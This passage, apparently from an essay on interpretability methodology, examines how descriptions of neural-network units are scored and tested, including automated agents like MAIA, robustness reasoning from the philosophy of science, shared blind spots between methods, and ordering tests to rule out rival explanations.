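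An artifact can also make a wrong label look right. When the researchers edited more photographs, they noticed that the edited versions sometimes had a different resolution from the originals, which could lower the activation by itself. A control that removed an unrelated object of similar size would show how much of the effect comes from editing. The published test has no such control, and it used neurons that were already strongly associated with their labels.

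### Precision and recall

A description can be wrong because it fits inputs that don't activate the unit or because it misses inputs that do. Two measures capture these errors:

precision = inputs that fit the description and activate the unit / all inputs that fit the description

recall = inputs that fit the description and activate the unit / all inputs that activate the unit

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on 100 of 10,000 photographs, 80 of red fruit and 20 of red traffic lights, and 0 on the rest. The dataset contains 400 photographs of fruit, including 100 of red fruit, and the neuron is active on all 40 photographs of strawberries. The AUC is the probability that a photograph that fits the description activates the neuron more than a random one does, counting ties as half.

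| Description | Photographs that fit | Active among them | Precision | Recall | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 40 | 40 | 100% | 40% | 0.995 | 0.63 |
| Red fruit | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 0.895 | 0.80 |
| Fruit | 400 | 80 | 20% | 80% | 0.595 | 0.39 |

"Red fruit" is the best description here, and the correlation ranks it first. The AUC ranks "strawberry" first, although it misses 60 of the 100 photographs that activate the neuron. The AUC mainly measures whether the described inputs activate the neuron, so a description loses very little by omitting other inputs that also activate it. SIEVE's activation rate and LINE's average activation favor narrow descriptions for the same reason.

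Another common score, the mean activation difference, has the same weakness:

(average activation on concept images − average on ordinary images) / standard deviation on ordinary images

According to *LINE*, neither this score nor the AUC passes all of the sanity checks that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng proposed in 2025 for measures of neuron descriptions. The paper still uses both to compare methods, but adds the correlation partly because both fail some of the checks. The two scores were only weakly related to the correlation, so a method can improve substantially on a standard benchmark without describing more of what the neurons do.

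Low precision was one problem with earlier automated descriptions. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons in 2023, and later work cites them for finding that such descriptions are often imprecise, because the neuron doesn't activate on inputs that fit the description. Generated inputs are good at exposing these false positives, but a generator tends to draw typical examples of a concept. Precision measured on generated pictures may therefore be higher than on ordinary photographs, where a strawberry, for example, might be small, half hidden or unripe.

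Pictures of the proposed concept cannot reveal triggers that the description leaves out. To measure recall, a researcher has to start from the unit's activations, ideally over the whole range, and check how many of the active inputs the description covers.

### An agent that chooses its own experiments

SIEVE and LINE follow a fixed procedure. Two years earlier, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that chose its own experiments, using the results of each to plan the next. It used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, to write short Python programs that called a set of tools.

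MAIA's tools could retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that activated a neuron most, generate pictures from a written prompt, edit pictures and measure the neuron's response. MAIA often began with the photographs and then tested specific ideas. For a neuron that seemed to respond to bow ties, it tested pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. It could also make images that rarely appear in datasets, such as a horse with antelope horns.

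A model that proposes a hypothesis may be biased toward it when interpreting the results. MAIA could therefore send the images to a new instance of GPT-4V, without the history of earlier experiments, to be described. The researchers found that MAIA still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions based on too few images.

"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" compares MAIA's descriptions of 100 neurons in each of three networks with those from MILAN, a model that labels a neuron from a fixed set of examples. Human experts using MAIA's tools also described a quarter of the neurons. For each neuron, a language model used each of the three descriptions to write seven prompts that should activate the neuron and seven that shouldn't, giving 42 prompts. Another copy of the language model then picked the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the seven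 that fitted it worst, and an image generator turned them into images.

Pooling the prompts helped test recall. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but a description mentions only trains, that description's "neutral" pictures may include a dog that another method proposed. The dog activates the neuron and exposes the omission. The researchers acknowledge that this works only if at least one method proposes dogs. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'.

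### Synthetic neurons with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built synthetic neurons whose selectivity they specified in words. Each one uses a program that can find any named concept in an image. The program marks the part of the image relevant to the chosen concept and returns the probability that the concept is present, which serves as the neuron's activation. MAIA could experiment on these neurons exactly as it would on real ones.

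MAIA again did better than MILAN and about as well as the human experts. Since the researchers knew the right answer, this is useful evidence that the agent's experiments can lead to it.

Real neurons are harder to describe than synthetic ones in at least two ways. A real neuron may respond to a pattern with no common name, whereas someone has already put every synthetic neuron's trigger into words. Synthetic neurons also lack the small irregular responses that made the curve detectors hard to predict on individual images, although they do respond irregularly when the detection program makes a mistake. Success on synthetic neurons is therefore a minimum requirement for a method like MAIA, but it doesn't measure how often the method describes real neurons correctly.

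Later agents have mostly kept MAIA's design and changed the model or the task. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapted MAIA's tools for an agent called SAIA, which can reuse results from earlier experiments in its code and run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) used a compact version of MAIA to label visual concepts. The agent is instructed to finish after 25 rounds and to prefer experiments with one to three prompts or edits. Small experiments need few resources, but drawing conclusions from too few images was one of MAIA's weaknesses.

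*Automating Interpretability with Agents* applies the approach to sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The agent can look for similar texts that don't activate a feature, steer the feature, and score its own explanation before revising it. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced both the explanations and the evaluations, so if it misunderstands a concept, it may well write a wrong explanation and then approve it.

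### Describing the effect on the output

SIEVE, LINE and MAIA describe what activates a neuron. A neuron's trigger depends on its incoming connections, while its effect depends on its outgoing ones, so the two can differ. For example, the feature that fired on business competition promoted the idea of war.

A neuron's description sometimes closely matches its causal effect. The SIEVE researchers found that neuron 39 in ResNet-50 responds mainly to cats' eyes, and that ablating it mostly reduces accuracy for cats and their relatives. The match is less reliable in language models. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-2 neurons had little causal influence on the concepts GPT-4 used to describe them.

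Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore compared descriptions based on inputs with descriptions based on outputs. For the input side, a language model read a feature's top examples. For the output side, it read a list of tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, which the researchers obtained in two ways. The cheaper way multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix U that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token:

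token scores = U · normalize(v)

This method takes one multiplication and no text, but it leaves out the effect of later layers on the signal, and it worked worse for features in early layers. The other method is a causal edit, in which the researchers raised the feature's activation while the model processed 32 short random passages and recorded which tokens' scores changed most on average.

The researchers tested the descriptions on 12,160 features in four language models, including 2,560 neurons. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers steered the feature and two random ones, and a language model had to pick which of the three resulting sets of text matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of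 guessing correctly.

Descriptions from top examples generally did better on the input test, and those from output tokens did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. On the output test for one group of autoencoder features in Gemma-2, the judging model picked the right text for 49.2 per cent of the descriptions from top examples, compared with 56.5 and 54.9 per cent for the two output-based methods. After allowing for lucky guesses, the real match rate was about 24 per cent for top examples and about 35 per cent for the better output-based method, so even the better descriptions failed to identify the effects of most of these features.

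Combining top examples with output tokens helped on both tests. For the same features, adding output tokens to the top examples raised the pass rate on the input test from about 57 to 67 per cent, so output tokens improved even the description of what activates a feature. The gain was small for individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where adding output tokens raised the score from 85.6 per cent to between 86 and 87 per cent. A method that wrote several descriptions from examples and kept the best one scored 89.8 per cent.

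The higher scores for neurons don't necessarily mean that neurons are easier to describe. These neurons nearly always have some activation, so a random description would pass about half the time. An autoencoder feature is usually inactive, and its description fails if the feature doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output description was a more general version of the other description. For the remaining 13, the two descriptions had no clear relation. One feature fired on references to political events and milestones but promoted words for days, weeks and months.

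The tokens that a feature promotes or suppresses can also help find inputs that activate it when the dataset contains none. The researchers used these tokens to build prompts for 1,850 features that had never fired on the available texts. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features in the models' running totals of layer outputs and 9.1 per cent of those in feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that opens a text, which is an unusual input, so these features may still fire very rarely in normal use.

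Scores also depend on the form of a description. Joining the separate descriptions worked best on the output test, while giving the language model all the raw data worked better on the input test. The researchers suggest that a longer description gives more chances of producing a sentence with the right word. They also cite a 2024 comparison by Paulo and colleagues in which several input-based scores were negatively correlated with a score based on interventions, so a high score on one kind of test is poor evidence about the other.

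Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used both new inputs and interventions to test groups of neurons that tend to fire together. More than three quarters of the groups responded more to sentences about the described concept than to neutral ones. Steering with the groups also produced the described concept more successfully than steering with autoencoder features. The researchers tried seven strengths in both directions and kept each feature's best result. This treats the methods equally, but it makes each feature's effect look more dependable than it would be at a fixed strength.

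### Limits of the proposing model and the generator

Automated methods can test thousands of units, whereas the curve detector researchers spent months on a family of ten. Automation is also good at producing deliberate counterexamples, which were previously scarce. But an automated loop can test only the concepts that its language model proposes and its image generator can produce.

LINE shows the first limit. For about three quarters of neurons, the winning label was one of the ImageNet class names it started with. It also failed to find "graduation attire" for one feature because none of the starting names led to it. SIEVE chooses from a fixed list, which contained 3,000 common words in its main test. Neither could easily describe the curve detector 3b:379, because no common word means "a curve with a radius of 60 pixels in one particular orientation" and that description doesn't fit into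 three words.

The generator causes other errors. When LINE proposed "weighted axis", the image generator failed to draw it, so the low score was not evidence about the neuron. For abstract concepts like this, the lighting and camera angle often affected the pictures more than the concept did. SIEVE's average activation rate fell from 84.4 per cent on a network trained on places to 75.5 per cent on one trained on satellite images, which look very different from what the generator draws. The choice of generator can also affect the comparison between methods. LINE's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 when it used a different generator from the benchmark's, though it still did better than the other methods.

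Image generators also reproduce the combinations of things that usually appear together in the photographs they were trained on. A generated picture of a volcano is likely to include smoke and a mountain, so a neuron that responds to smoke could pass a test for "volcano", just as it could with real photographs. Generating a volcano without smoke, or smoke from a chimney, would distinguish the two explanations. The loop will run that test only if the model, or a person checking its work, proposes smoke as an alternative explanation.

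## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Hundreds of automated tests can all miss the same explanation, so more agreeing results don't always mean stronger evidence. Philosophers of science have studied this problem in other fields and hold, as a general principle, that agreement between methods supports a hypothesis to the extent that the methods would fail in different ways.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of reaching it. He describes four steps for checking this:

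1. Use a variety of independent methods.
2. Look for what stays the same in their results.
3. Work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain any cases where the methods disagree.

He argues for using several methods with a simple calculation. If a chain of reasoning has m steps and each fails with probability p, the whole chain works with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. If m separate routes lead to the conclusion and one good route is enough, they all fail with probability pᵐ. With p = 0.1, a chain of ten steps works about 35 per cent of the time, while three separate routes all fail once in a thousand times.

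Both formulas assume that the failures are independent. Wimsatt warns that researchers can easily believe this when it isn't true, as happened with group selection, which is natural selection between whole groups of animals. Almost all of around a dozen mathematical models by different biologists had predicted that it would rarely matter. M. J. Wade's experiments on flour beetles then showed a strong effect. Wade found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker, and every model made at least three of them. Some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection, so bias against it doesn't explain the agreement. Wimsatt attributes it to simplifying habits that the modelers shared.

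The philosophers Stegenga and Menon explain that independence between methods is supposed to ensure that their agreement comes from the thing under study, not from an error-prone feature they share. Many philosophers have taken this to mean that the methods should have different physical or theoretical bases, like two microscopes that work on different principles. A difference of this kind isn't enough for neurons. Feature visualization and dataset examples use quite different computations, but both usually look for a unit's strongest responses, so both can miss a weaker trigger.

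### How a shared blind spot changes the odds

Suppose a researcher has three tests for whether a unit has only one trigger or also a hidden second one. Each test passes with probability 0.9 if the unit has one trigger and 0.3 if it has two. A single pass therefore multiplies the odds in favor of one trigger by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the tests are independent, three passes multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A researcher who started with even odds would now be about 96 per cent confident that the unit has one trigger.

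Now suppose that, when a second trigger exists, there is a 25 per cent chance that all three tests are blind to it, perhaps because it is too weak to show up among the strongest responses. In that case each test still passes with probability 0.9. To keep each test's overall rate at 0.3, the probability must be 0.1 in the other 75 per cent of cases:

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

Each test is exactly as good on its own as it was before. But if there is a second trigger, the probability that all three pass is now

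0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.183

If the neuron has only one trigger, the probability of three passes is 0.9³ ≈ 0.729, compared with 0.183 if it has more than one. Three passes therefore multiply the odds of a single trigger by 0.729/0.183, or about 4. Someone who started with even odds would be about 80 per cent confident that the neuron has only one trigger.

| Tests passed | Odds multiplied by, if independent | Odds multiplied by, with the shared blind spot |
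|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.98 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 4.00 |

With the blind spot, the multiplier cannot exceed 1/0.25 = 4, however many tests of this kind the researcher runs. The third test hardly matters. Even a failure would lower the multiplier only from 3.86 to 3, compared with a drop from 9 to about 1.3 if the tests were independent.

Even if the probability of a shared blind spot is 5 per cent instead of 25, three passes multiply the odds by only about 13, less than half the 27 they would give with no shared blind spot. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured how often the methods for studying neurons share a blind spot.

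The value of a test depends on which explanations the earlier tests have left open. Suppose a different kind of fourth test passes with probability 0.1 in the blind-spot cases but can't detect any other second trigger, so it passes with probability 0.9 in those cases, just as it does when there is only one trigger. Its overall pass rate with a second trigger is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.7, so on its own it multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. After the other three tests have passed, however, it raises the multiplier from 4 to about 35, because if the unit does have a second trigger, it is almost certainly one that those tests couldn't detect.

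### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach's central argument in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) is that a new method adds useful diversity if it can eliminate a rival explanation that the earlier methods had not ruled out.

His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains from one plant kept moving when he suspended them in water. He first thought only that plant's pollen did this, but pollen from other plants moved too. He also ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause by showing that powdered minerals moved.

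These experiments were far from independent because they shared most of their set-up. A mistake in how Brown suspended the particles could have affected them all. Schupbach argues that each was still valuable because it eliminated a particular rival explanation. In the ideal test, the hypothesis strongly predicts a result and the rival strongly predicts that it won't occur.

How much ruling out a rival supports a hypothesis depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. Suppose someone sees the top photographs for the curve detector 3b:379 and assigns a probability of 50 per cent to curves, 30 per cent to clocks and 20 per cent to explanations they haven't thought of. More photographs of clocks would not change these probabilities. But if a drawn curve with no clock around it activates the unit strongly, that practically rules out clocks. If this result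 fits the unnamed explanations as well as it fits curves, the probability of curves rises to 50/70, or about 71 per cent, and the probability of the unnamed explanations also rises, to about 29 per cent.

Schupbach rejects independence as a definition of diversity, but researchers can still use Wimsatt's condition to judge when they can safely multiply the odds from several tests. Schupbach's account is more useful for choosing the next test, although it helps less with a rival that nobody has thought of. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account for agreement between theoretical models. Tests on a neuron are closer to Brown's experiments, because researchers run them on the network itself.

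### Blind spots that methods for studying neurons share

Suppose a researcher believes that a unit detects concept X and that the network uses the unit for X. The table lists seven ways this belief could be wrong or incomplete. "Misses" means that the method would usually give the same result whether or not the belief has that problem.

| Possible error | Feature visualization | Top dataset examples | Drawn stimuli | Ablation | Steering |
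|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit also has a weaker trigger | Misses | Misses | Can catch, if someone draws it | Can catch, if measured class by class | Misses |
| The real trigger is something that usually accompanies X | Can catch | Misses | Can catch, if varied separately | Misses | Misses |
| A second trigger is missing from the dataset | Can catch, if it is strong | Misses | Can catch, if someone draws it | Misses | Misses |
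| Another concept suppresses the unit | Misses | Misses | Can catch, if someone adds it | Misses | Misses |
| The result holds only for unnatural inputs or activations | Misses | Can catch | Misses | Misses, unless the replacement values are realistic | Misses |
| The network doesn't use the unit for X | Misses | Misses | Misses | Can catch | Misses |
| The network spreads X over several units | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

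Feature visualization and top examples both miss four of these errors. For the other three, each method can be used to correct the other, so their agreement counts as some evidence.

Ablation adds more evidence than another set of top examples would, because it can show that the network doesn't use the unit. But it can agree with the top examples for the wrong reason. For instance, the hypothetical X-ray neuron responds to a hospital's markings, but its top examples show cloudy lungs. Removing it makes the network worse at diagnosing pneumonia because the network relies on the markings. A neuron that detected cloudy lungs could produce both results too. Self-repair can cause the opposite problem by making a unit that the network uses look unnecessary.

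Steering is weak evidence against every error in the table because it can work through a route the network never uses. It is still good evidence against the claim that the unit has no influence.

The table doesn't show how likely each error is, so counting its cells won't measure how independent two methods are. A weaker second trigger may be far more common than a trigger missing from the dataset. The shared gaps may help explain why people in the occlusion experiments did no better with photographs and visualizations together than with one kind alone, although those experiments didn't test this directly.

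### When the analyst links the tests

Drawn stimuli can reveal several errors, but only if the analyst chooses the right thing to draw, and the analyst has usually already seen the visualization or the top photographs. If the first picture looks like dog heads, the analyst is likely to draw dog heads, measure how ablation affects the dog classes and look for dogs in the output after steering. The same guess then determines what each method tests.

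The results can all be correct and still miss something important. A unit that responds strongly to dog heads and weakly to car fronts would pass every one of these tests. Passing confirms that dog heads trigger the unit, but it doesn't help decide whether something else does too. Each test is equally likely to pass whether or not there is a second trigger, so a pass leaves the odds of one unchanged.

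A second analyst may not help if both analysts start from the same picture. In Wimsatt's example, biologists with opposing views made many of the same assumptions. The second analyst would help more if they didn't know the hypothesis and saw examples from the whole activation range.

A vague hypothesis causes a similar problem. The description "responds to things associated with animals" could cover fur, grass, a food bowl, a veterinary clinic and perhaps a car with a dog in it. If almost any result would count as a pass, the pass rate will be about 0.9 whether or not the description is right, so even ten passes won't change the odds that it is right.

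Changing the hypothesis after a failed test also weakens the evidence. Suppose the analyst in the example of three independent tests can turn half of all failures into passes by rewording the hypothesis. The pass rate then rises from 0.9 to 0.95 if the neuron has one trigger, and from 0.3 to 0.65 if it has a hidden second one. Three passes now multiply the odds in favor of a single trigger by (0.95/0.65)³, or about 3, instead of 27.

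Researchers still need to revise descriptions, because their first guesses are often wrong. The redescription of unit 4a:406 as a detector for tilted circles was reasonable, but a description made to fit known results needs testing against new ones. For example, the unit's response to a drawing of a tilted circle in an unusual setting would be better evidence than the responses that prompted the change.

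### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Nobody can look up what a neuron in a large network does to check whether the methods gave the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a device that engineers already understand. They applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, and could record or disable any of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviors.

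Jonas and Kording first disabled one transistor at a time, much as a researcher might ablate single units, and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. Some were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game happens to depend on while it starts.

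They also measured how often each transistor switched on at different brightnesses of the last pixel displayed. A few had strong tuning curves. The researchers knew that the five transistors they showed had no direct connection to a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game, although the curves alone could suggest that the transistors control or detect brightness.

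Other methods partly succeeded. One looked for regions of the chip whose past activity helped predict activity elsewhere. It correctly found that the registers, which hold small amounts of data, affect the accumulator, where the processor stores results. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method summarized the activity of all the transistors with a few underlying signals. Some of these closely matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those matches were real but didn't explain how the processor computes.

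Jonas and Kording didn't test how often the methods agreed on the same transistor, but two methods could agree on a wrong conclusion. Suppose a transistor has a strong tuning curve for brightness and is necessary for Space Invaders. Both results could come from an operation that the processor happens to need at that stage, even though together they seem to suggest that the transistor helps draw the game. Testing the processor on a single arithmetic operation would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers likewise suggest that they could learn more from disabling transistors if they could isolate one function at a time.

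The comparison with neural networks has limits. Training gives some units in a network a recognizable role, such as detecting curves, whereas a transistor is usually too small a part to have a role that can be named this way. The researchers also observed the processor only as the games started, and did not choose its inputs. Someone studying an image network can draw a curve, rotate it and remove everything else from the image. So the experiment gives more reason to distrust ablation and patterns in ordinary activity than to distrust carefully chosen stimuli.

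Network researchers can also reply that they can read the weights. Olah and colleagues relied on connections for three of their seven arguments about curve detectors, and saw nothing in the weights to suggest a second cause of firing. Reading the weights has an advantage over drawing stimuli because every input to the unit has a weight, including inputs no one thought to test. Olah and colleagues also expected arguments from the weights to remain easy to apply to units in later layers.

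But Jonas and Kording had the equivalent of all the weights, a complete map of the connections between the processor's transistors. They could use it to simulate the processor accurately, yet the methods they applied still didn't explain how the processor works. Having all the connections is therefore far from enough to understand them. The hand-built curve circuit is good evidence that the Circuits researchers understood the connections they studied, but the small weights they left out could together contribute to a weak second trigger.

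Reading weights also isn't independent of the other methods. A strong weight from an early curve detector is informative only if that unit really detects curves, and its label may have come from a visualization and some top examples. If an explanation goes back through five layers and the label at each layer is right with probability 0.9, Wimsatt's formula for a chain gives a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, that all five are right. Testing the labels separately would make the chain more reliable.

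### Voting between neuron-ranking methods

Some researchers have used agreement between methods as a measure of quality. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues compared six methods that start with a concept, such as a part of speech, and rank a language model's neurons by how closely they relate to it. They had no list of correct neurons to check the rankings against.

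A common alternative is to train a classifier on the neurons a method selects and measure how well it recognizes the concept. But a classifier can learn from almost any large enough group of neurons. In one test on parts of speech in BERT, a classifier using 100 neurons picked at random from a layer of 768 was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the best method. This approach also tended to give higher scores to methods that use a similar classifier to choose their neurons.

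Fan and colleagues therefore proposed treating each method as a voter. They expected neurons that several methods find to be more informative, and suggested that this agreement might be a signal of correctness. Their simpler score compares the sets of top neurons, S₁ and S₂, from two methods:

overlap = neurons in both S₁ and S₂ / neurons in either S₁ or S₂

A method's AvgOverlap is its average overlap with the other methods. NeuronVote also takes order into account. It gives each neuron more points the higher the other methods rank it, ranks the neurons by total points and measures the method's overlap with that ranking. The table gives the scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in three layers.

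| Method | How it ranks neurons | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | Difference in average activation between words with the concept and other words | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | Weights in a classifier, with both of the penalties below | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | Weights in a classifier, with a penalty that sets many of them to zero | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | Weights in a classifier, with a penalty that keeps them all small | 0.177 | 0.362 |
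| IoU | Overlap between words that strongly activate the neuron and words with the concept | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | A classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations and adds one neuron at a time | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | None | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Every method did better than random selection, so the agreement isn't just chance. Probeless had the highest scores here, and in one layer it shared 66 per cent of its top neurons with LCA, even though Probeless only compares averages and LCA trains a classifier. The overlap of up to 64 per cent between LCA and Lasso is less impressive, because they are variants of the same classifier and we would expect them to select many of the same neurons. Ridge belongs to the same family but overlapped much less with the others, so similar construction doesn't guarantee agreement.

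Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of voting methods could "form a lobby" and skew the result. A new method that found a completely different set of neurons would also score badly, even if it was right. They hope to reduce these problems by including many methods based on different theories, and they compare pairs of methods to look for lobbies.

All six methods can make the same mistake even though they are based on different theories, because they all use the same labelled words and look for neurons whose activations are associated with the label. For example, if the concept is proper nouns, all six could give a high rank to a neuron that responds to capital letters, since most English proper nouns begin with one. Their agreement also wouldn't show that the model uses the neuron, because none of them changes the neuron to see what happens to the output.

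Low agreement can also be misleading. If several neurons carry the same information, two methods may identify different ones and both be right. Fan and colleagues note that different sets of neurons can learn a concept and that there may be no single correct answer.

Consensus therefore seems useful for finding methods that deserve a closer look, such as the Gaussian method, which scored very low. But before using consensus as a substitute for correctness, researchers would need to show that neurons with more votes do better on a test that is independent of the voting methods. They could ablate neurons that most methods chose and neurons that only one method chose, then compare how much each group affects the model's handling of the concept. They could also train small networks in which they know where the information is.

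### Choosing the order of tests

If agreement is valuable mainly because it rules out rivals, a researcher should decide what the rivals are before running most of the tests. A practical order would be:

1. Use a visualization and some dataset examples to suggest a hypothesis. Write it down precisely enough that a result could contradict it, including what the unit should do with weaker examples and what the network should lose without the unit.
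2. List the rival explanations. The table of shared blind spots can suggest some, such as a weaker trigger or something that usually accompanies the concept.
3. For each possible test, write down the result that each explanation predicts and what will count as a pass.
4. Run the test on which the hypothesis and the most plausible remaining rivals differ most.
5. Update the probabilities and choose again. If the hypothesis fails, revise it and test the new version on inputs that played no part in the revision.

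Suppose a visualization and the top nine photographs suggest that a unit detects dog heads. A researcher gives this explanation a probability of 50 per cent. They give 30 per cent to the unit detecting fur texture, and 20 per cent to it detecting dog heads and, more weakly, car fronts. The table shows how likely each test is to pass under each explanation.

| Result that counts as a pass | Dog heads | Fur texture | Dog heads and, more weakly, car fronts |
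|---|---|---|---|
| Another photograph of a dog's head activates the unit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A patch of fur without a head doesn't activate it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Images from the middle of its range include no car fronts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Another dog photograph can't change the probabilities, even though it would seem to confirm the hypothesis. A pass on the fur test would raise the probability of the dog-head hypothesis from 50 to about 68 per cent, compared with about 59 per cent for a pass on the car test, so the fur test should come first. If it passes, cars are the most plausible rival, and a pass on the car test would then raise the probability to about 87 per cent.

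This calculation covers only explanations the researcher has thought of, so a test that doesn't depend on that list is worth including. For example, someone who hasn't heard the hypothesis could describe a random sample from the unit's whole activation range. If they describe something unexpected, the researcher can add it to the list and design a test for it.
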